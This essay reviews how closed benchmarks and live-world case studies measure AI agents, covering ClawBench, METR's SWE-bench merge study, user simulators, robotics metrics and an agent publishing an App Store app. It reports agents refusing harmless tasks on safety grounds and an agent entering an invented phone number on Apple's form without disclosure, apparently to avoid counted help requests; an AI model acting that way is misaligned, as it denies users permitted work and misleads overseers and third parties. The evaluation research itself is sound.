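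ClawBench's software blocks the final request, which it identifies by its web address, type and required fields. Agents sent a matching request in only 111 of the 1,224 runs. Of 177,687 other requests that could have changed something on a server, 464 contained words such as "checkout" or "payment", but inspection showed that none of these had triggered an irreversible action.

A match doesn't prove that the agent succeeded. In one run, a shop's checkout page sent a matching draft with empty address fields while the agent was still filling in the form. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, therefore compares the whole run with a human's run on the same task. It receives video, screenshots, network traffic, the agent's messages and browser actions, and any blocked request. The agent may take a different route from the human. It fails if a CAPTCHA stops it, but passes if it did everything correctly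 up to a demand for phone verification.

| Model | Success rate | Median browser actions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 |

No model solved 68 of the tasks. The success rates add up to 215 passes, nearly twice the number of runs with a blocked request. So in at least 104 of the passes, the judge had no final request to inspect and relied on the other evidence.

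Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 93.46% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 84.97% of GPT-5.4's. The figure for GPT-5.4 is worse than it looks. The judge passed 10 of its runs, the reviewers passed 13, and they disagreed about 23. If $x$ is the number of runs that both passed, then

$$(10 - x) + (13 - x) = 23, \qquad x = 0$$

The judge and the reviewers did not agree on any success for GPT-5.4. By the same calculation, they agreed on 47 of the 51 successes that the judge reported for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4's score is low whether the judge or the reviewers grade it, but we can't tell from their verdicts which tasks it can do.

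Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs and labelled what went wrong, sometimes with more than one label per run. Their labels allow a rough division between lack of skill and other causes:

| What went wrong | Runs | Lack of skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Bot detection stopped the agent | 8 | Mostly not |
| The agent stopped before submitting | 7 | Unclear |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | Unclear |
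| The agent chose the wrong product | 4 | Yes |
| The agent kept acting without progress | 3 | Yes |
| The agent invented information for a form | 2 | Yes |

If bot detection stopped the same share of all 102 failed runs, it accounts for about 31 of them. Even if Sonnet 4.6 would have completed every one of those tasks, its success rate would have been only

$$\frac{51 + 31}{153} \approx 54\%$$

Bot detection probably doesn't explain most of the failures, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate. Some of the detection depends on the harness. Agents in ClawBench left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with about 200 for people, and never moved the mouse continuously. A harness that typed more slowly might avoid detection on more websites.

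Refusals are harder to separate. Zhang and colleagues say that agents refused some harmless tasks because of safety policies, but don't count these cases. They describe the runs that stopped before submitting as hesitation, but some look more like breakdowns. In one, Sonnet 4.6 put a cleanser and a serum in the cart, reached the checkout, and stopped after three minutes, partway through typing the street address.

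GPT-5.4's failures mostly came earlier. In at least half of its runs it sent no web requests, so it never opened the site, and it ended 85 of the 153 runs itself. OpenAI reported 92.8% for the same model on Online-Mind2Web. The two tests differed in harness, kind of task and grading, but both use live websites, so the difference between closed and open tests can't explain the gap in scores.

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison has the same problem. Models score far higher on WebArena and OSWorld than on ClawBench, and they conclude that strong performance on existing benchmarks doesn't transfer to everyday tasks on live sites. But the tasks also differ. OSWorld tests the use of desktop programs, and neither it nor WebArena consists mainly of long forms full of personal details. The graders differ too, and developers usually report scores from their own harnesses. Easy tasks and lenient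 grading inflated WebVoyager's scores even though it uses live sites. To isolate the effect of the live web, someone would have to rebuild ClawBench's tasks on copies of the sites and run the same models on them with OpenClaw and the same judge.

### Newer evidence from the web

Bot detection can stop agents on read-only tasks as well. *WebHarbor* (2026), which rebuilds real websites so that evaluators can reset them, reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks in its experiments. An agent that fails all of those tasks can't score above about 62%. OpenAI reported a score of 92.8%, so blocking probably depends heavily on the browser and internet connection, unless OpenAI treated blocked tasks differently. Two teams could therefore measure very different drops in the same model's score between a copied site and the live web.

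*AdvSim2Real* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It trained an agent in a simulated web, where a model generates the pages, and then tested the original agent and three later versions on the same 150 tasks in an actual browser. The last version's success rate in the browser was 20.0 to 27.2 percentage points higher than the original's, depending on the kind of task, so training in the simulation evidently helped outside it. But the evaluators supplied the pages in the browser too, so the experiment doesn't test live sites. The two settings also differed in how the agent saw the page, how the software read its actions and how the evaluators graded the result. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of these differences.

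Yuan and colleagues fill WebForge's generated sites with images, product details and news from live websites. Making test sites more realistic in this way may help their scores predict performance on real sites, but only paired tests on both kinds of site can show how much.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Some closed tests simulate a business instead of a website. In Vending-Bench, by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Andon Labs and Anthropic also put an agent in charge of a real one in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the agent's instructions to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. The agent, named Claudius and based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could take notes, search the web and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging service.

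Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. According to The Decoder, employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. Anthropic's *Project Vend* concludes that the company would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, and attributes the failures partly to the model and partly to how the company set it up.

In a later phase, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 ran the business, with customer-tracking software and new machines in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, though The Decoder reports that the agent could still be manipulated and made legal errors. Anthropic kept changing the set-up and says there was no clear boundary between the phases, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

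Project Vend can't show how well Vending-Bench predicts real profits, because the two had different customers, products and tools. Project Vend's customers also worked at an AI company, and may have tried harder to talk the agent into bad deals than people in other offices would. The real shop is more useful for finding features to add to a simulated one, such as customers who bargain. To measure how well simulated results predict real ones, researchers would need to run several models in both shops under the same rules, and each real trial would take weeks.

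### Passing tests and being fit to merge

With software, researchers can keep an agent's work the same and change only the grader. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, did this with SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to decide whether a patch (a change to the code) solves a problem. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches by five models. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects and were not told whether a patch came from a person or a model.

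The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which suggests that their decisions are partly a matter of taste. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%. For example, a model whose patches the maintainers approve for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of

$$\frac{34}{68} = 50\%$$

The adjusted rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, while the rest didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program.

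This is strong evidence that the tests overstate how many patches a maintainer would accept as submitted, because the tasks, agents, harness and patches were the same. It is weaker evidence about how useful the agents are, because they had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR also thinks better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different today.

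METR also found that the adjusted approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that led the field at their release. This estimate is too uncertain to show that the gap is growing.

In a 2025 comparison, METR's own staff reviewed patches by one model on 18 tasks. The 2026 study has more tasks and models, and its reviewers know the projects. But its human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study. The 24-point gap may therefore not apply to larger changes, which give reviewers more to object to.

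### Simulated customers and real people

Researchers can also change only the user. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. A language model plays the customer, and a script compares the final database with the expected one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people and kept the same 165 tasks, agent (GPT-5.2) and script.

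The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The simulated customers tended to be easier to help. They gave their names, email addresses and order numbers immediately, while real participants often left out information the agent needed. 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

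Four models trained specifically to imitate users had the opposite effect, lowering the agent's success rate below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues think these models followed the instructions for their role poorly. A capable agent can fail if the simulated customer forgets which flight to change.

The size of the error depends on the simulator. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates within each group. Success rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 17.2 for GPT-5.1, a newer model. Batches of human participants differed from each other by 8.1 points on the same measure, so by this standard GPT-4o predicted the results almost as well as another group of people would have.

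Participants reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the script marked as failures and in about 67% of those it marked as successes, so the script's verdict was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the agent had helped. The participants may also have been wrong, since they couldn't see the database and might have believed in a refund that never happened. They were also only playing customers, with none of their own money at stake.

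Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, show that a simulated customer can predict an agent's success rate accurately for some people and not for others. They tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. Its success rates with a simulated customer ranged from 0% to 100% across six levels, with three tasks at each level, so the simulated average was 50%. When people took the customer's role, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, more than 10 points below the simulated average.

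Errors on individual tasks can also be large even when the average is good. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderate tasks too easy.

Their evidence for hard tasks is weaker than it seems because they chose the tasks using only five simulated runs each. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 30%, it will fail all five runs with probability

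$$0.7^5 \approx 17\%$$

The agent probably scored low on some of the "hardest" tasks because of bad luck, and would have scored higher on a second try with the same simulator. Luck is a less likely explanation for the moderate tasks. The agent scored 60% on those in simulation, below its 67.8% average over all the retail tasks, so a second try should, if anything, have raised the score. With people, the score was much lower, though this finding rests on three tasks.

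More humanlike simulators may not solve the problem. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) compared several methods and found that the ones whose messages seemed most human did not always best reproduce the agent's success rate and failures with people. Their own method reproduced these outcomes better than other persona-based methods. They tested it mainly on conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, so the result isn't independent evidence about how people behave.

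### Correlation and rank violation

Robotics researchers run the same policies (programs that choose a robot's movements) on a real robot and in a simulation of the same scene, so they can measure how well the simulated scores predict the real ones. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced the SIMPLER simulated environments, uses two measures that would work equally well for agents on websites.

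The Pearson correlation, $r$, measures how closely the real and simulated scores follow a straight line. It is 1 if they follow a rising line exactly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The mean maximum rank violation measures how costly the simulation's ranking mistakes are. Let $R_i$ be policy $i$'s real success rate. For each pair of policies, the violation is

$$V_{ij} = \begin{cases} |R_i - R_j| & \text{if the simulation reverses their order} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

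The measure takes the worst violation for each of the $N$ policies and averages them:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j V_{ij}$$

Suppose three booking agents have these success rates on live sites and in two different closed tests:

| | Live sites | Closed test 1 | Closed test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Agent B | 55% | 80% | 40% |
| Agent C | 30% | 40% | 70% |
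| Correlation with live sites | | 0.92 | −0.12 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 3.3 points | 16.7 points |

Closed test 1 reverses A and B, which are 5 points apart on live sites. The worst violation is 5 for both of them and 0 for C, so the average is

$$\frac{5 + 5 + 0}{3} \approx 3.3$$

Closed test 2 also reverses one pair, but B and C are 25 points apart, so the average is 16.7. The rank correlation would be 0.5 for both tests, although a clinic that relied on test 2 to choose between B and C would make a much larger mistake. The SIMPLER paper introduced its measure for this reason. A reversal between two policies with nearly equal real scores may just reflect noise in the real trials.

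Neither the correlation nor the rank violation shows whether a test is too easy for every agent. Closed test 1 overstates the live scores by 10, 25 and 10 points, an average of 15, but subtracting 15 points from each closed score would change neither measure. To estimate how often an agent will succeed, as well as which agent is best, readers also need the average difference between closed and live scores.

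*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that the Pearson correlation is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. This is likely to matter for web agents, since the leading ones are often only a few points apart. Correlations can also be misleading when researchers pool tasks, as *H2RBench* (2026) does by calculating them over 16 combinations of method and task. If some tasks are easy in both settings and others are hard in both, the correlation can be high even if the simulation ranks methods poorly within a task. The benchmark also reports rank violations for each task, which helps readers check for this.

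Later robotics results are mixed. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) lists strong correlations with real-world results for SIMPLER and a newer system, PolaRiS, and a correlation of 0.989 for RoboWorld, which generates video of the robot's actions and has a model judge them. But when *AutoEval* (2025) compared SIMPLER with real trials, a policy called Open-π₀ did very poorly in simulation at putting an eggplant in a sink and very well on the real robot. Policies may react differently to the same flaw in a simulation, so a high correlation for earlier policies doesn't guarantee a good prediction for a new one.

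Running more simulated trials doesn't make up for a simulation that predicts real performance poorly. SureSim, a method that combines many simulated trials with a few real ones, gives more precise estimates of real performance only when the simulated results predict the real ones well. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that SureSim did no better than the real trials alone when the correlation between simulated and real results was low.

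### Which way closed scores err

The controlled comparisons suggest that closed tests usually overestimate success in real use when they leave out a difficulty or check only part of the result. Most of τ-bench's simulated customers were too helpful, and SWE-bench's tests overlooked problems that maintainers cared about. These flaws caused large errors, up to 14 points in τ-bench and about 24 in SWE-bench. Bot detection should have a similar effect for web agents, but its size is uncertain because the ClawBench study did not include runs of the same tasks on copies of the sites.

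Closed scores can be too low when part of the test doesn't work. WebArena's scripts rejected correct answers, some simulated customers couldn't play their role, and SIMPLER's environment made a good policy fail. Some researchers also argue that benchmarks in general understate what agents can do with more time and help. Rankings are more reliable than scores only if the errors affect all the agents about equally, and the results for Open-π₀ show that they don't always.

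Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose an agent books the right appointment in 80% of tasks on a copy, but the grading script misses a tenth of its successes. The closed score is

$$0.9 \times 80\% = 72\%$$

Suppose an agent can complete 80% of bookings in a closed test, but a fault in the evaluator's script lowers its score to 72%. If live clinics' sites block a tenth of its bookings and it completes 80% of the rest, its real success rate is also 72%. The closed score predicts this rate only by coincidence. Repairing the script would raise the score to 80% and make the prediction worse.

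## What can one long task in the real world show?

Most of the scores discussed so far are averages over dozens or hundreds of fairly short tasks. Kapoor and colleagues argue that an open-world case study of one or a few long tasks can show what agents do at their best, and that benchmarks tend to miss this.

### Why a benchmark can mislead in both directions

Benchmark scores can be too high partly because tasks must be specified precisely to be graded automatically, and developers can then train models on tasks specified in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues note that Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for training models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. A model may improve a lot on such tasks but much less on work that is hard to specify. Benchmarks also leave out many of the complications of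 real tasks. For example, copies of websites leave out pop-ups.

Benchmark scores can be too low because an agent may fail for a reason that has little to do with the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA or a crash. A person can fix such problems in one run, but not in hundreds. Small budgets can also lower scores. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on their case study. At that price, a benchmark with 300 tasks would cost $300,000 for each agent, so the budget per task is usually far smaller.

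They argue mainly that the right evaluation depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A clinic choosing a booking agent needs to know the agent's typical performance, but a regulator or an app store needs to know what agents can do now with a generous budget and some help, because the same ability may be cheap and common a year later. An average over many small tasks is a poor guide to what agents can do with that support.

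### Five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues classify an evaluation along five dimensions. The table applies them to a typical benchmark and to two case studies, their own iPhone app and a compiler that Anthropic's agents built:

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | iPhone app | C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness: does the agent deal with live services or people? | Usually not | Yes, Apple's App Store | No |
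| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours | 45 minutes of work, then ten days of review | Two weeks |
| Number of tasks | Dozens or hundreds | One | One |
| Human intervention during the run | None | Five times | People monitored the run |
| Method of evaluation | Average score | Outcome and close reading of logs | Mostly qualitative, with test suites |

No single criterion decides whether an evaluation is open-world. Claude Plays Pokémon ran inside a sandbox, an environment sealed off from outside services. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played a children's video game there and got stuck in one part for about 80 hours. Kapoor and colleagues include this run and the compiler because each was a single long task with human intervention and a qualitative assessment. But they also report in their survey that people did nothing beyond setting up the Pokémon run, so it seems to meet just three of the five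 criteria.

A definition this loose is fine for collecting examples, but it means that two "open-world evaluations" may have little in common. The App Store experiment, for example, provides evidence about how agents cope with outside institutions, while the sandboxed evaluations provide none.

### An app in the App Store

The experiment was the first from CRUX, a project that Kapoor and colleagues set up to run regular case studies. They chose a simple app because they knew that agents could write code and wanted to find out whether one could handle the bureaucracy around it: security certificates, a public privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's reviewers.

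The team used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, the harness from ClawBench. The agent had its own virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. The team judged success mainly by whether the app appeared in the App Store, and also counted how often the agent needed help.

The agent took about 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

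People intervened five times. According to Kapoor and colleagues, four interventions were due to Apple's rules or the set-up. A person had to approve two-factor logins, because Apple stops software from doing so, and the agent had to ask the team to log in to the developer account. People also restarted OpenClaw after a crash and approved the app's release. The fifth intervention was avoidable, because the agent couldn't find login details that the team had already given it. When a team member suggested reusing them, it found a stored access key in its files and carried on.

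Kapoor and colleagues describe the agent's forgetting of its login details as a memory problem and say that it was still able to log in. That seems too generous. A ten-day task requires the agent to keep track of what it has, so forgetting the login details is a failure at part of the task.

Development and submission cost only $25. Nearly all of the other $975 went on checking whether Apple had replied, which the agent did every five minutes instead of at OpenClaw's default interval of 30. At first this cost $35 an hour, which would have come to

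$$\$35 \times 24 \times 10 = \$8{,}400$$

over ten days. Partway through, without any instruction to save money, the agent began to hand the checks to subagents (helper agents with less text to read) and to keep shorter notes. The cost fell to $3 an hour.

On Apple's form, the agent entered an invented phone number from a range reserved for fiction. It asked for help with the login details but not with the phone number. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions contributed, since they had told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help. They discovered the invented number only when they later reviewed the logs, and Apple never objected to it.

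Apple also overlooked a sound switch that did nothing and a screenshot with obvious formatting errors. Its approval therefore shows that the app met the store's minimum standard, which is lower than most users would like. Because the reviewers raised no objections, the run doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection, which is one of the harder parts of publishing an app.

### What one success says about the success rate

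One success proves that success is possible, but it says very little about how often the agent would succeed. If the true success rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in $n$ attempts is $p^n$. The 95% lower confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For a single success, the bound is 5%. An agent that fails 19 times out of 20 would still produce such a result once in 20 tries, so we can't rule it out with much confidence. Longer series of successes would narrow the range, at a price:

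| Successes without a failure | 95% lower bound on the success rate | Cost at $1,000 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $1,000 |
| 5 | 55% | $5,000 |
| 10 | 74% | $10,000 |
| 20 | 86% | $20,000 |
| 59 | 95% | $59,000 |

Even 59 successes would be evidence only about this breathing app and others like it. An app that takes payments or stores medical data would require different forms and probably stricter review.

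Kapoor and colleagues accept most of this. They say that case studies can't rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents, and that a best-case result is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. They recommend reporting success rates over several attempts, or per dollar, where feasible. But they report no such rate for the app, although 59 runs up to the point of submission, at $25 each, would have cost only $1,475. Repeating the live part of the task, which is the reason for doing the study, would have been much harder to justify, because it would have meant submitting 59 breathing apps to Apple.

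Four weeks before they published, Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple that spammers might soon use agents to submit apps in large numbers. A low success rate might be enough for this, because spammers can tolerate failure. If only one submission in ten got through, the development cost would still be only $250 per published app. Apple requires a person to set up each developer account, which would slow a spammer down. But the warning depends mainly on whether an agent can publish an app at all, and one run is decent evidence that it can. That run should be much less convincing to a small business that wants an agent to publish its only app, because the business needs that particular submission to succeed.

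Selection is another problem. If ten teams each try something that works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

If only successful teams publish, readers will see one success but not the nine or so failures. Kapoor and colleagues did disclose their two rehearsals. In their survey, most case studies lacked at least one basic element, such as public logs or a record of human help, and reports often came only from the people who ran the experiment.

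### What did the C compiler prove?

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues report that the compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests written for GCC, a widely used compiler, and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

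Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared the result with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Programs built with the agents' compiler ran more slowly than those built with GCC, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. Once the compiler reached about 100,000 lines, the agents' bug fixes began to break things that had worked. Kapoor and colleagues mention a complaint that the compiler, as supplied, failed to compile a simple "hello world" program.

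Kapoor and colleagues think the two sides were arguing about different claims. The project was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software people would want to use. They suggest there would have been less to argue about if Anthropic had said clearly which claim it was testing.

This is a sensible diagnosis, but the case also weakens their argument. They object to benchmarks because any task precise enough to grade automatically is precise enough to train for. A C compiler fits that description well, because the language has a detailed specification and other people had already written thousands of tests. A two-week run shows that the agents can keep working, but the objection still applies. The App Store task is a better example of what benchmarks miss, even though the agent's part took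 less than an hour.

### Two rejected papers

A later CRUX experiment produced failures. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was whether changing a language model's internal weights can control its "persona", its stable patterns of behaviour. The other was how to detect that a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8, again with OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing credit to answer each question and write a paper. The original papers' authors then reviewed the results.

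The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. In the study of tables, the agent tried a few detection methods, found that none worked well, and concluded that no method of that kind could work. The reviewer called this a huge leap.

As evidence about a success rate, two failures are as weak as one success. By the same reasoning as before, the 95% upper bound on the agent's chance of acceptance is

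$$1 - 0.05^{1/2} \approx 78\%$$

The reviews and logs are more informative than the count because they show that the papers did not fail narrowly, and they suggest why. The agents did all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and people helped only with logistics. But the agents gave up good ideas after small, weak tests. In the persona study, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When its automated reviewers kept rejecting its drafts, it added caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a bigger budget for model use would probably not have changed the outcome.

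Kirgis and colleagues repeated the study of tables using GPT-5.6 Sol and its own harness, Codex. The resulting paper had many of the same faults, although some of its experiments may have been weak because this agent spent all its money in just over two days. The rerun makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the earlier failures.

Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. Their median estimate of the chance of a "weak accept" or better was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck in them, but the agents did not. Written predictions like these make it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious.

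Several things could have made the results look worse than they should. The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and had spent months on their own answers. Some of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human help. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. The paper calls its results "early evidence". The title of Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), makes a stronger claim than two papers can justify, though the text calls the findings tentative.

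Kirgis and colleagues contrast these failures with the app's success and suggest that agents handle engineering better than open-ended research. This is plausible, but the grading also differed. Apple accepted an app with a broken switch, while the papers had to satisfy experts on the exact question. If an experienced iPhone developer had reviewed the app as strictly, it might have failed too.

### Credit, repetition and the six recommendations

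Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for future case studies:

1. State which ability the study measures and what a success would imply.
2. Let people help with incidental obstacles, and record when, why and how they do so.
3. Analyse the agent's logs in detail and publish them.
4. Monitor the agent during the run, for example with a second agent that flags unusual actions.
5. Rehearse first, to find faults in the set-up.
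6. Report the cost along with the result.

These measures would improve most of the case studies in the survey. Live monitoring might have caught the invented phone number before Apple received it. But the measures don't fully answer three objections.

Human help makes it hard to say what the agent achieved. A record of the help lets readers judge, but somebody still has to decide which obstacles were incidental. Kapoor and colleagues counted the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure fault, and admit that this was a judgement call. They are right if the study is about Claude Opus 4.6. If it is about the complete agent, including its harness, the crash was the agent's own failure, and anyone who uses OpenClaw may have the same problem. In the research experiment, people gave the agents an extra 24 hours and told them to rewrite their papers more clearly. The final papers were therefore not entirely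 the agents' own work, although a human researcher might get the same help from a colleague.

When a team publishes the logs of a run, other researchers can check what the agent did. They may also find things the team missed, since the logs of a long task can be hundreds of millions of tokens long. But the logs don't make the run repeatable, and researchers can't learn from one set of logs whether the agent would do the same again.

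The world also changes between runs. Kapoor and colleagues accept this for the sake of realism, because standardization is part of what makes benchmarks unrepresentative. But an early warning is more useful if later runs are comparable enough to show how fast the ability is spreading. If Apple tightens its reviews to keep out apps made by agents, a better agent could fail next year where Opus 4.6 succeeded. Publishing the logs of the first run also makes comparison harder, because a later agent with internet access might find and follow them.

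The research experiment partly avoids this, because Kirgis and colleagues can repeat the procedure with new unpublished papers whose answers aren't online. But some questions will be harder than others, so they would need many papers to tell progress from luck. Each one takes experts days to review.

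## What does each kind of test reveal about adaptation?

The agent that published an iPhone app found a cheaper way to check for Apple's reply, although nobody had told it to save money. This is a kind of adaptation, but people use the word for several abilities. One is coping with something unfamiliar, as when an agent that has only used one clinic's booking site has to use another clinic's calendar. Another is recovering when something changes during a task, such as when another patient takes the slot the agent was about to book. A third is learning from experience, so that the first ten bookings help with the eleventh.

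An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it may handle any calendar it encounters but keep no record of earlier bookings, so it never gets faster. When an agent fails on a live site, it is often hard to tell which ability it lacked. Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) point out in *SkillShift-Bench* that task content, page design and technical conditions often change together on live sites. Controlled tests keep the task the same and change only the page design or only the technical conditions.

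### The same task in a different design

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) contains an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs modelled mostly on different periods of the web. Some of the oldest designs put the search box at the bottom of the page, while a modern version of the shop has pop-up advertisements. The articles, products and 231 goals are the same in every design, so if an agent does much better in one design than in another, the design is the likely cause.

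They tested small open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Some of these can read a page either as HTML, the code behind it, or as a screenshot with labels on the buttons and links. The table gives two models' success rates in their worst and best designs:

| Model and input | Worst design | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 20.4% | 27.8% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, labelled screenshots | 2.6% | 21.4% |
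| Gemma-3 12B, HTML | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B, labelled screenshots | 7.4% | 14.8% |

People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every design. Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents that rely on screenshots are more vulnerable to redesigns. The Qwen results support this, but Gemma's success rate varied by about 7 points with either kind of input. The test set contains only 103 of the goals, so 7 points is about seven goals, and some of the variation may be chance. Larger models may also vary less.

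Training on a single design can make an agent worse at the others. The text-only model Qwen-3 4B completed 18.8% of tasks in a modern design before training, but only 9.7% after training on examples from the oldest design. When Ishmam and Marino trained it on five designs, its success rate in the sixth, which was left out of training, rose from 23.0% to 29.7%. Variety probably helped, but we can't tell how much because the five designs also supplied about five times as many examples.

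A redesign changes many things at once, but *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to change only one control. On its imitation of a rail booking site, the agent can pick 4 October from a pop-up calendar in one version of a task and has to type it into a date field in another. Both controls write the same event to the site's log, so the same script can grade both versions. The benchmark has 65 original tasks and 87 variants, on six sites in Russian. Of the variants, 82 change only one thing, either the colour theme (12) or a control (the other 70).

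For a control $w$, let $D_w$ be the original tasks that have a variant with a different version of $w$, and let $V_w$ be those variants. Emelyanov and colleagues define an agent's sensitivity to the control as the difference between its success rates $S$ on the two sets:

$$\Delta_w = S(D_w) - S(V_w)$$

They have not yet reported this difference for any agent, because their leaderboard entries don't separate originals from variants. The formula also needs some care. Suppose an agent always fails a hotel task and always completes a rail task, however it has to enter the date. The hotel task has three date variants and the rail task has two, so

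$$\Delta_w = \frac{0 + 1}{2} - \frac{0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1}{5} = 0.1$$

The agent seems to lose 10 points when the date control changes, although the change made no difference. Evaluators can avoid this error by averaging the variants of each task before comparing them with the original.

### Recovering from a fault

*WAREX* tests recovery by adding faults through a proxy, a program that relays messages between the agent and the website. The proxy can delay a page, replace it with an error message or add a pop-up. Neither the agent nor the website has to be changed.

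In the main experiment, GPT-4o attempted three benchmarks, with a different harness for each. The table shows how often it succeeded normally, with simulated network errors, and with the same errors plus an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary fault:

| Benchmark | No fault | Network errors | Network errors and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
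| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

Because the tasks, model and harness stayed the same within each row, the errors almost certainly caused the large drops in the third column. Why the agent failed to recover is less clear, and the reason seems to differ between benchmarks. On WebArena it mostly gave up, and the average run shrank from 12.6 steps to 3.2. On WebVoyager, the instruction restored nearly all of the lost performance, so the agent could recover but usually didn't try the right thing without it. The instruction may have helped so much because it overrides WebVoyager's harness, which sends the agent to Google when it meets an error. On REAL, the instruction lengthened the average run from 6.3 steps to 19.0, but the agent completed four tasks instead of five.

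The software that controls the browser also seems to matter. Agents that used Playwright did worse when a page's scripts were delayed by more than 5 seconds, while the agent that used Selenium coped with delays of up to 30 seconds. But the Selenium agent was also the only one tested on live websites, which load many more scripts, so the type of site may explain part of the difference.

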